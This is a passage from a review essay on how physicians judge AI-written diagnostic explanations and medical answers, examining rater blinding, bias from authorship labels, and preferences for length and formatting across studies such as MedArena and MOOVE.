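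To blind the responses, a program extracted the individual diagnoses from each one, and a locally run language model spelled out acronyms, so that "PE" became "Pulmonary Embolism". The program then turned the diagnoses back into a ranked list and kept the first five. An emergency physician compared 100 of these lists with the originals and found the meaning unchanged in 99. The other had become a list of follow-up tests, which the researchers corrected by hand. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) includes a similar check, in which raters looked for clinically significant differences between blinded outputs and the original notes.

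Two other attending physicians then graded the lists on the Bond scale. They had already read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, to establish the final diagnosis. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
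| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over Physician 1 was nine patients at triage and two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two points. By admission, all the writers could read what the treating doctors thought was wrong, which may partly explain why the gap narrowed. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI and machine learning at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release's claim that the model outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to write a second opinion, without managing a patient in real time.

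### Did the blinding work?

For each list, the graders also guessed whether a person or a model had written it, or answered "can't tell". One grader guessed correctly for 15.2% of lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.6%. The other guessed correctly for 3.1% and couldn't tell for 94.4%. Brodeur and colleagues describe the blinding as successful.

The percentages of correct guesses are low mostly because the graders rarely guessed. If all these figures are shares of the same 911 graded lists, the first grader guessed on 16.4% of them (about 149) and was right on 15.2% (about 138), so 93% of that grader's guesses were correct. The second guessed on 5.6% (about 51) and was right on 3.1% (about 28), so 55% were correct.

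Two of the four writers were models, so guessing should give about 50%. The second grader's guesses are consistent with chance, but the first grader's are far above it. The alternative reading is that 15.2% and 3.1% were the accuracies among committed guesses alone. Both graders would then have been wrong nearly every time they ventured an answer, which is much harder to believe. (The preprint gives the second grader 2.7% correct and 84.6% "can't tell", implying an accuracy of 18% among committed guesses. A misprint for 94.6% seems more likely.)

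So the blinding worked for most lists but not all. Even a bare list of diseases can contain clues about who wrote it. The physicians may sometimes have listed only two diagnoses where a model listed the full five, or they may have named diseases less precisely.

Imperfect blinding is unlikely to explain the model's lead. If the first grader's definite guesses about authorship were spread evenly, they would cover about 12 lists per writer at each point in care. A strong bias towards AI on those lists could in principle shift a result by several patients. But graders using the Bond scale compare each list with a known diagnosis, which limits favouritism, and the two graders had to resolve their disagreements before the analysis. The second grader almost never had a view about who wrote a list.

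The greater limitation is that this blinding removed the explanation itself. It would reduce both the long and shorthand explanations for the woman with the swollen calf to "1. Pulmonary Embolism, 2. Pneumonia". Fluent prose and bold type therefore cannot account for o1's lead in the emergency experiment, but the experiment also can't show whether physicians would recognise an AI's diagnostic explanation, or whether the reasons in it were good.

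### Quality as a cue to authorship

The CaBot rater who listed "well reasoned" among the signs of a human author may have been using quality to guess the source. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*. They had 11 language models write vignettes, or short descriptions, of invented patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, using three levels of detail about each patient. The lowest level gave only basic facts such as the patient's age, occupation and type of trauma. The second added statements of the kind that patients make about their symptoms. The third also included a diagram of how the patient's psychological processes affected one another, such as how avoidance might increase a sense of threat.

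One hundred clinicians, about half of them nurses and about a quarter physicians, rated a random selection of the vignettes and said whether each seemed AI-written. They gave 1,600 sets of ratings.

| What the model received | Average clarity (1–3) | Vignettes called AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 1.58 | 77.8% |
| Basic facts and patient statements | 2.16 | 50.8% |
| Basic facts, patient statements and diagram | 2.68 | 14.7% |

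Ratings for relevance and importance rose in almost the same way. Among models given the same information, those with higher clarity scores also tended to have fewer vignettes attributed to AI. In the fullest version, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the two highest average clarity scores, and clinicians never attributed their vignettes to AI. Clinicians attributed 28% to 31% of the vignettes by the three most recognisable models to AI. Across all 11 models, the published averages give a correlation of −0.77 between clarity and the share attributed to AI.

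AI wrote every vignette in the study, so the clinicians were wrong more often when the writing was better. Oren and colleagues caution that the 14.7% does not mean the other 85% were indistinguishable from human writing, since a yes-or-no question does not record how sure the clinicians were. The study also had no human-written vignettes, so it is unclear how often the same clinicians would have suspected AI in a colleague's work. The physicians in the discharge-note test suspected AI in 31.7% of the human notes, about twice the rate for the best vignettes here, although the texts and raters were very different.

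The clinicians may have reasoned that good writing must come from a person. They may instead have suspected AI first and marked the vignette down for it, an effect the next section examines using stated labels. Or one property of the text may have driven both answers. A vignette based on a few basic facts is likely to be generic, which makes it less useful to a clinician and closer to what many people expect from a chatbot. Giving the models more information changed the vignettes' detail, quality and apparent authorship together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

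The CaBot data have the same ambiguity, but comparing the ratings within each pair could help resolve it. If the raters credited the better text to the expert, the pairs they got wrong should be those in which CaBot scored higher. Buckley and colleagues report the ratings as overall distributions for CaBot and the experts, which don't show whether this happened.

The clinicians in Chu and colleagues' study may be a counterexample. They preferred the AI case reports more often than the published ones, but identified the source at chance level. If they had consistently assumed that the report they preferred was the human one, they should have scored below chance, unless their preference for the AI reports was only slight. Quality is probably one cue among several, and raters may use it differently depending on what they expect of AI. A physician who thinks that models reason badly will take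 a careful argument as a sign of a human author, while one who expects models to be more thorough than busy doctors could attribute the same argument to a machine.

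## Does believing that an AI wrote the text change the score?

Raters who believe that an AI wrote an explanation may score it differently than if they believed a colleague wrote it. Researchers call a preference for human advice algorithmic aversion, and the opposite preference algorithmic appreciation. To measure either one, they can show the same text to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that a physician wrote it and the other that an AI did. For the woman with the swollen calf, both groups would read the same long explanation. Any difference in their average scores, beyond chance, would come from the label.

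When raters are told truthfully who wrote each text, the AI label appears only on AI-written texts. If those texts score lower, the raters may dislike the label or the writing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect.

### Chest X-ray advice under two labels

The best evidence about physicians comes from two online experiments in the US and Canada. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and advice consisting of findings and a main diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, and for each physician it was wrong in two of the eight cases. Some physicians read that all the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist.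 Both descriptions gave the source a track record on par with experts.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment, which used the same cases and labels with 223 physicians, but all the advice was correct. The experiment also varied whether arrows on the X-ray showed what had led to the diagnosis. In both experiments, physicians rated the advice from 1 to 7.

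| Raters | Change in rating under the AI label | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, 2021 | −0.53 | 0.001 |
| Internal and emergency physicians, 2021 | −0.22 | 0.165 |
| Radiologists, 2023 | +0.02 | 0.81 |
| Internal and emergency physicians, 2023 | −0.04 | 0.65 |

In 2021, the radiologists took off 1.00 point for wrong advice and about half as much for the AI label. The other physicians took off only 0.40 for wrong advice.

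Gaube and colleagues concluded that only the radiologists, the experts at this task, showed algorithmic aversion, but the evidence that the radiologists differed from the other physicians is weak. The gap between the two groups' penalties is 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The other physicians may have applied a smaller penalty, or none.

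The rating is also ambiguous because it averaged four questions, and only two were about the findings. Those two asked how much the physician agreed with the findings and how useful they were. The other two asked how much the physician trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. A radiologist could think the findings equally good under both labels and still trust Dr. Johnson more. Answers to the four questions were correlated, but without separate results for each question, it is unclear how much the label changed opinions of the advice itself.

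The penalty did not appear in the second experiment. Gaube and colleagues write in their abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher, but their results show almost no difference, and in their discussion they report no convincing evidence of either aversion or appreciation. For advice without arrows, the estimated effect of the AI label across all physicians was +0.03 (95% CI −0.19 to 0.25). Arrows raised ratings by 0.25 points, and the label's effect was much the same with or without them. An arrow is a very limited explanation, though, so this result may not carry over to a written argument.

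### Why the penalty disappeared

One possible reason is that physicians in the first experiment, unlike those in the second, saw the adviser make mistakes. Earlier research had found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. Gaube and colleagues compared ratings of correct advice without arrows, the only condition common to both experiments. Advice labelled as AI was rated lower in the first experiment (4.96 on average) than in the second (5.28), while advice labelled as human was rated nearly the same in both (5.28 and 5.26).

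This comparison fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two samples were recruited two years apart. Differences in attitudes to AI or self-reported knowledge of it did not account for the change, but something else might have. Physicians in the first experiment also did not penalise a wrong answer significantly more when it came from the AI, so any loss of trust must have affected ratings of its correct advice too. Comparing each physician's ratings before and after the first wrong case would be a more direct test.

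If the explanation is right, the size of the penalty depends on what else the raters have read. A panel that finds two bad explanations in a set written by AI might mark down the rest, which it might not do if the whole set were good.

Physicians' ratings were also a poor guide to whether they followed the advice. In the 2021 study, radiologists gave lower ratings to advice labeled as AI, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of either group's final diagnoses, so physicians apparently relied on the AI as much as on a colleague. In the 2023 study, physicians rated the two equally but were more accurate under the AI label. Because all the advice was correct, higher accuracy meant that they agreed with the AI more often.

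### Studies closer to written explanations

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether labeling written diagnostic reasoning as AI-written or human-written changes how physicians score it. The closest studies looked at answers to medical questions. They compared raters who knew the source of the answers with raters who did not, but they did not label AI answers as human-written or human answers as AI-written.

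*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' answers to 150 patient questions from a health website with GPT-3's answers to the same questions. Three physicians who knew the sources rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate and less complete than the doctors'. Six other physicians who did not know the sources rated the two sets about equally.

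This result is consistent with aversion to AI, but it could also reflect the habits of a few people. Shekar and colleagues did not assign physicians to the two conditions at random. The three who knew the sources had rated the AI answers for an earlier part of the study before rating the doctors' answers. The very small p-values come from treating 150 combined scores as independent observations. They show that these three physicians marked the AI down consistently, but give little indication of whether three others would have done so. GPT-3 is also several generations old, and physicians may expect more of current models.

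In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), the same five physicians rated answers first with and then without being told the source. In the first stage, each physician took five real clinical dilemmas to three systems (GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a system built for healthcare), asking up to ten questions per dilemma. They rated the final answers knowing which system had produced each one. In the second stage, each physician submitted five new dilemmas and received four unlabelled answers to each, three from the same systems and one that a researcher had written without AI. The median rating of the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

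It would be easy to conclude that knowing the source made no difference, but much else changed between the stages:

- The dilemmas were new, and may have been easier or harder to answer.
- In the first stage, the physicians questioned the systems themselves and decided when to stop. In the second, researchers did the prompting.
- The researchers gave the second set of answers a common layout, length and style, while the first set was unedited.
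- A human answer now sat beside the AI answers and could have changed what the physicians expected of them.

The AI answers also differed between the stages. Reviewers judged 99% of the checked citations relevant in the first stage, but 86% in the second. These changes could have offset a label effect. For instance, physicians might have marked answers down for coming from an AI in the first stage, but marked them up because they had steered the conversation themselves. The result does suggest that, overall, the two ways of using the systems left these five physicians about equally satisfied.

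The blinding was also only partial. The physicians knew that one of the four answers was human, so before reading they could assume a 75% chance that any given answer came from an AI. If a rater's penalty for AI authorship is proportional to how likely they think it is, moving from certainty to 75% removes only a quarter of the penalty. A half-point penalty would then produce a difference of about an eighth of a point between the stages. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that 25 matched pairs would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about half a point if scores varied widely, or a quarter of a point if they varied less.

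The second-stage comparison is cleaner because the human and AI answers addressed the same dilemmas. Physicians rated the human answers significantly higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but not significantly higher overall (p = 0.10). The study tested nine such differences without correcting for the number of tests, so the three significant ones are tentative.

### Evidence from laypeople

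Experiments with the general public more often find that AI involvement lowers ratings, though usually only modestly. Shekar and colleagues randomly told 100 people that a set of medical answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The more accurate AI answers averaged 4.55 out of 5 for trustworthiness when labelled as a doctor's and 4.10 when labelled as an AI's. The labels had little effect on most other ratings, including how complete the answers seemed. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated an imaginary physician's competence at 3.85 on average when nothing mentioned AI, and at 3.66 when the physician used AI for diagnosis.

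These people were judging whether to trust someone, and often didn't know enough to check the content. A physician grading a differential diagnosis can compare it with the case, so the label should affect the rating less. However, the radiologists in the 2021 study could check the X-ray and still gave lower ratings under the AI label.

### Stated labels and private guesses

Even in a blinded study, raters may guess who wrote a text, and that guess can affect their scores. Researchers can randomly assign the authorship labels they show raters, but raters base their guesses on the text itself, so the effect of a guess is hard to separate from the effect of the text's quality. The vignette study by Oren and colleagues had this problem because the versions that clinicians less often attributed to AI also contained more detail.

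A better test would compare raters who read the same text but guessed differently about who wrote it. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, collected data that would allow this. For each of 15 studies, eight urologists read the published abstract and versions by Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, 60 abstracts in all. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one and rated its quality. They agreed about authorship no more than chance would predict (kappa −0.009), so some readers must have attributed many of the abstracts to a person while others attributed the same ones to an AI.

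Hack and colleagues report that an abstract's apparent quality had little to do with whether urologists identified its author correctly. Believing that AI wrote an abstract could still have affected its score. If that belief always lowered scores, correct guesses would go with lower scores for AI abstracts and higher scores for human ones, and the two effects could cancel out. A better test would compare the scores given to the same abstract by urologists who guessed "AI" and those who guessed "human", whether or not they were right. Even then, cause and effect would be uncertain, since a urologist who disliked an abstract might suspect AI for that reason.

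Laypeople's guesses about whether an AI wrote a text don't seem to outweigh their judgment of the text itself. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, participants compared two summaries of a medical consultation, one by GPT-4 and one by a general practitioner. Most preferred the AI summary on three of four questions, both among those who correctly identified it and among those who thought the other summary was the AI's. The survey used only one pair of summaries, though, so the AI's may have been good enough to outweigh any penalty for being thought AI-written.

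### Which way each belief biases a comparison

When labels are honest, aversion to AI lowers ratings of AI text relative to physician text, compared with perfect blinding, and appreciation of AI raises them. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. It had 500 people rate non-medical advice by humans and a language model, under labels that were independent of the true source. The model's text scored 0.59 points higher than human text, and an AI label lowered scores by 0.31 points compared with a human label. If the two effects add together, honest labels would shrink the model's lead to 0.28 points, and swapped labels would widen it to 0.90.

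Under blinding, the bias depends on how often raters suspect each kind of text. If they take a fixed penalty off any text they believe is AI-written, then:

> change in the AI's lead = −penalty × (share of AI texts believed to be AI − share of human texts believed to be AI)

The table applies this to guesses from several studies, leaving out "unsure" answers, to show how an aversion to AI would have changed the AI's lead.

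| Setting | AI texts believed to be AI | Human texts believed to be AI | Change in the AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 100% | 0% | −100% of the penalty |
| Urology abstracts, GPT-5.5 | 57% | 38% | −19% |
| Urology abstracts, Claude | 40% | 38% | −2% |
| Hospital discharge notes | 35% | 32% | −3% |
| CaBot case discussions | 27% | 73% | +47% |

Blinding can therefore remove nearly all the bias even when raters often suspect AI, as long as they suspect it equally often in human and AI text. It fails when their guesses tend to match the true source. CaBot's raters suspected AI more often in the experts' text than in CaBot's, so a half-point penalty for suspected AI text would have added about a quarter of a point to CaBot's lead over the experts. If raters preferred text they believed was AI-written, every sign in the last column would flip.

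The calculation treats all guesses as equally confident and assumes that the belief affects the score, not the other way round. Urologists recognised GPT-5.5's abstracts most often and rated them below the human ones for quality. Their belief that an AI wrote these abstracts could have lowered the scores, or it could have resulted from their low opinion of the quality.

Readers often can't tell which row of the table a study belongs in. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a 2024 review of 142 studies, found that 41 reported blinding their raters, 20 did not blind them, and 80 gave no information about blinding. Some scores, such as o1-preview's near-perfect R-IDEA scores, are too high for aversion to have lowered them much, though appreciation could still have raised them.

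## Do physicians prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers?

When clinicians compare two AI answers to the same medical question, they tend to choose the longer one. They may like length itself, but longer answers may also contain more reasons, come from better models, or use more bold type. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of people's choices. Most of the data come from general medical questions, so they are only indirect evidence about diagnostic explanations.

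### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI system one number for its strength. The probability that raters prefer A's answer to B's depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

> gap = strength of A − strength of B
>
> probability that raters prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If two models are equally strong, raters have a 50% chance of preferring either one. The stronger model's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1 in strength and 88% with a gap of 2. Software searches for the strengths that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Leaderboards usually rescale the results so that an average model scores about 1,000 and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

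In this basic version, anything raters like about a model's answers raises its strength, including the layout. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, dealt with this by adding style to the gap. (Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare chatbots.) With terms for length, lists and bold type, the gap becomes:

> gap = strength of A − strength of B + a × length difference + b × list difference + c × bold difference

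The coefficients a, b and c measure how much raters favour each feature, and the software estimates them together with the strengths. Li and colleagues divide the difference between two answers on each feature by their combined total, so a 40-word answer counts as much longer than a 20-word one, but a 520-word answer counts as about the same length as a 500-word one.

Suppose A writes 3,000 characters and B writes 2,000. The length difference as a share of the total is 1,000 / 5,000, or 0.2. If the length coefficient is 3, length adds 0.6 to the gap between A and B. If A is also stronger by 0.4, the total gap is 1.0 and raters prefer A 73% of the time. With answers of equal length, they would prefer A only 60% of the time. The basic model has no length term, so it would attribute the whole gap to strength.

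This separation works only if the lengths vary. If A always wrote 3,000 characters and B always wrote 2,000, the same votes would fit either a strength gap of 1.0 with no length preference or a length coefficient of 5 with no strength gap. To tell these apart, researchers need comparisons in which A wrote less than usual or B wrote more than usual, or comparisons with other models.

### Bold type, lists and length in MedArena

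In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied style control to clinicians' choices between AI answers. Clinicians enter their own questions on the study's website, read answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and pick one answer, a tie or neither. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 preferences across 12 models. More than 84% of the clinicians who gave their credentials were physicians.

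The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. This 15% difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the full model, however, length no longer had a significant effect, while bold type and lists did. The coefficients appear to be per standard deviation. If so, the last column shows how often an answer would win with one standard deviation more of the feature than an otherwise equal rival.

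| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 0.63 | 0.30 to 1.01 | 65% |
| Lists | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.05 | 40% |
| Length | 0.12 | −0.07 to 0.32 | 53% |
| Citations | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 | 53% |
| Headers | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.22 | 52% |

Clinicians favoured bold type but were less likely to choose answers with more bulleted items. One clinician praised an answer for having "more information instead of just a list".

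Clinicians may have preferred answers with bold type because they were skimming. Half of the comparisons took 55 seconds or less, but a typical pair of answers was about 8,200 characters long, or roughly 1,200 words. Few people can read that much medical text in under a minute, even if they start while the answers are still appearing.

The result for lists is less certain. Chatbots often bold the first words of each bulleted item, so lists and bold type tend to occur together. The model can then separate their effects only through answers that have one without the other, and an overestimate for bold type tends to come with an underestimate for lists. The counting method could make this worse. Wu and colleagues counted a list item wherever a hyphen or asterisk came before a space. Since asterisks also mark bold type, a literal version of this rule would count many bold phrases as list items,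 and it would miss numbered lists.

Wu and colleagues conclude that length does not meaningfully contribute to clinicians' perception of quality once the other factors are controlled, but the data don't rule out a modest effect. At the top of the MedArena interval, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 58% of the time. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI in global health, human evaluators had 1.20 times the odds of giving a higher score for each standardised unit of extra length. This equals a coefficient of about 0.18, well within the MedArena interval, although the two studies measured length and preference differently.

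The length coefficient may also be small because the models' estimated strengths already include some of the effect of length. Some of MedArena's higher-ranked models wrote longer answers on average. If clinicians preferred those models partly because their answers were longer, and each model's answers usually varied little in length, the analysis would attribute most of that preference to model strength.

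Style control barely changed the rankings, although GPT-4o overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for first place. The ratings with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96, but a correlation can stay high even if every lead shrinks. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 257 points to 161, which lowers its expected win rate in their comparisons from 81% to 72%. Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points, so the exact change is unclear, but style may account for a good part of some leads.

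Only about a fifth of the queries were about clinical cases and diagnosis, which would be roughly 300 preferences if clinicians voted equally often on each kind of query. Wu and colleagues report one set of style coefficients for all queries, so these may not apply to diagnosis. Clinicians explained 153 of their choices, and what they valued depended on the task. Across all queries, about a third of their reasons concerned depth and detail and about a fifth concerned accuracy, but for queries about communicating with patients, 60% concerned presentation and clarity.

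Li and colleagues found that length was the dominant style factor for general users in Chatbot Arena and that formatting mattered much less. Clinicians may differ from the public in this respect, but MedArena is too small to establish that they do.

### Do surface features outweigh safety?

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) found that the answers clinicians chose were generally longer than the ones they rejected. The study examined whether clinicians choose the safer answer, using 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries. The data came from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians choose the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians also score both answers on several criteria from −2 to +2, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content.

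The main analysis of clinicians' reasons covers the 5,168 comparisons with complete data. The table compares each clinician's choice with the same clinician's scores.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower | Same score | Chosen answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

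Elhassan and colleagues combine the first two columns and report that the chosen answer scored no higher than the other in 39% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. They take this as evidence that preference is a poor guide to safety. But nearly all of these cases were ties, which are common on a five-point scale. Two safe answers can both earn a 2, and the clinician still has to choose between them. When the scores differed, the chosen answer scored higher 93% to 97% of the time.

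That agreement between scores and choices probably makes the choices look better than they were. A clinician who liked an answer for its clear layout might also have scored it as more accurate, in which case the scores wouldn't be an independent check on the choice. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria, so something else must have decided the choice.

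Elhassan and colleagues then tested how well groups of features predicted the clinicians' choices. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for one that predicts every choice with certainty. The last column converts pseudo-R² into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the answer the clinician chose.

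| Features in the model | Pseudo-R² | Probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Safety: scores for accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Surface: length, and scores for clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All features | 0.731 | 83% |

The full model also includes whether an answer contained a refusal to help or a referral for further care, but these features alone explained almost nothing (0.0002).

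Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does. They convert the fits into shares of 51.6% for surface and 48.3% for safety, but this counts the overlap between the groups twice. Comparing each group with the full model shows what it adds to the other:

> surface adds to safety: 0.731 − 0.551 = 0.180
>
> safety adds to surface: 0.731 − 0.588 = 0.143
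>
> overlap: 0.551 + 0.588 − 0.731 = 0.408

More than half of the full model's fit is overlap that either group could account for. An answer that scores well for accuracy usually scores well for clarity and completeness too, so the data can't show which of these the clinician cared about. Surface adds only 0.037 more than safety, and Elhassan and colleagues give no margin of error for the difference.

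The result also depends on how Elhassan and colleagues grouped the features. They counted completeness as a surface feature, but it depends on the clinical content. For the woman with the swollen calf, an answer that never mentioned pulmonary embolism would be both incomplete and dangerous. They also left the scores for clinical reasoning and handling of uncertainty out of the safety group, although these were available for about three-quarters of the comparisons. Moving completeness to the safety group could easily reverse the result. The surface group also has three features to safety's two, and an extra feature can only improve this kind of fit. They do not report how well length alone predicted the choices, so the 0.588 is not evidence that clinicians reward long answers.

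The comparison between whole models has a different weakness because, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge, the models did not all face the same tasks. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS, had failing scores for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred. But some models had to interpret images of heart tracings, a specialty in which 86.9% of answers failed on accuracy, while others were given no images. Physicians chose between two answers to the same case, whereas a failure rate also depends on how hard the cases were. A model given mostly heart tracings could be preferred to its rivals on nearly all of them and still have one of the worst failure rates.

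### Long AI answers and short physician answers

Physicians usually write much shorter answers than chatbots do, so studies that compare the two are often also comparing short answers with long ones. Some of the best-known studies use r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer answers to patients' questions. These answers are medical advice, not diagnostic explanations for colleagues.

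In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) compared physicians' replies to 195 questions from an online forum with ChatGPT's answers. Three health professionals judged each pair without being told who wrote which answer. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgements. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52.

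Ayers and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the longer physician replies:

| Physician replies included | Judgements favouring the chatbot |
|---|---|
| All | 78.6% |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% |

The chatbot's lead over an even split fell by more than half, from 28.6 to 12.0 percentage points. Even the longest quarter of physician replies was too short for a fair comparison, because it included replies of little more than 62 words and the published averages imply that its mean was at most about 175. If the physicians' replies had been 211 words long, the chatbot's lead might have been smaller. That wouldn't show that length caused the rest of the lead, because physicians who wrote more may also have thought harder about the question or known more about the subject.

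Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, ran a similar study with newer models. They asked 52 physicians to rank answers by GPT-4, Meta AI and a forum physician. GPT-4 ranked above the physician in 118 of 150 comparisons (79%), almost the same share as in the 2023 study. The study neither controlled nor reported the length of the answers, and Brooks and colleagues suggest that the models' fluency, organisation and visual formatting may explain the preference. Both studies compared a chatbot's finished prose with informal forum replies, so they could have the same bias, which makes their similar percentages weaker confirmation than they appear.

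One remedy is to limit the length of the chatbot's answers. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the average length of physicians' answers to 200 cancer questions from the same forum. Oncology physicians then rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5.

| Author | Average words | Average quality |
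|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.56 |

GPT-4 kept most of its advantage even though its answers averaged nearly the same length as the physicians', and Claude's 58 extra words came with a gain of only 0.04 points. Length therefore probably does not fully explain the chatbots' higher scores. But similar averages do not mean that the two answers to each question were similar in length. The physicians' answers varied much more in length than GPT-4's, and if a few long replies raised the physicians' average, most of GPT-4's answers were still longer than the physician's answer to the same question.

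Medical evaluators can also strongly prefer shorter answers when the longer ones contain more errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 with physicians at a German drug information centre on 70 questions, nearly all from other physicians. The centre's answers had a median of 77 words and the chatbot's 186, but three medical evaluators preferred the centre's answers in 97% to 100% of cases. They found factual errors in 33% to 56% of the chatbot's answers, against 6% to 17% of the physicians'. They also recognised the AI text almost every time, so a dislike of AI may have contributed to their preference.

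### Why adjusting for length can mislead

The long explanation for the woman with the swollen calf has 74 words and the shorthand has 21. Of the 53 extra words, 17 give the reasons for and against pneumonia, and most of the rest spell out abbreviations or complete sentences. A length term counts all 53 words equally. If raters care only about reasons, and one model writes longer explanations because it gives more of them, adjusting for length would attribute some of that model's lead to length and rate its reasoning too low. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own method.

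Very short answers often leave out something important. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical AI system tested on HealthBench Professional, which deducts points for long responses. Responses under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they omitted required clinical points. The average was 0.68 for responses of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. Above 5,000 characters, the penalty for length outweighed any gain.

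Varying the length of responses experimentally does not necessarily isolate the effect of length, because a model asked for more detail adds clinical content as well as words. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, default or detailed responses. The median length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's responses rose from 506 characters to 1,905, and its score rose too, but the researchers note that their estimate combines the effects of length and content.

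An adjustment can also hide a real preference for length. In the MOOVE data, longer answers failed on accuracy in 49.6% of ratings and shorter ones in 24.1%, perhaps because harder cases led to longer answers. If longer answers also contain more errors than shorter answers to the same case, raters' dislike of the errors could roughly cancel out their preference for length. The length coefficient would then be close to zero, even though the same raters would choose a padded answer over an equally accurate short one.

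Length is hardest to separate from quality when one model writes much more than the others. *CLR-voyance* (2026) compares its own model, also called CLR-voyance, which supports decisions about hospital patients, with three others. For spine patients, raters chose the longer answer in 98.7% of the comparisons that had a winner. The paper attributes this to its model listing clinical content more exhaustively, so raters who preferred that model usually also chose the longer answer. In the comparison with GPT-5 on obesity cases, the longer answer won only 37.0% of the time.

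How much length helps may depend on how long the answers already are:

- In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models*, a study of advice on hip replacement, GPT-4 averaged 62 words and GPT-4o 78. Doubling the length went with 16 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating, or 10 times after adjusting for which system wrote the answer.
- In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, longer answers scored higher for quality (a correlation of 0.36), mainly because of the specialists' own answers, which had a median of only 47 words.
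- In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions*, the models averaged 294 to 462 words, and experts rated longer answers slightly lower for quality (a correlation of −0.24).

We would expect this pattern if extra words help mainly by adding content that was missing. But the three studies differ in many other ways, and none of them can show that length caused the ratings.

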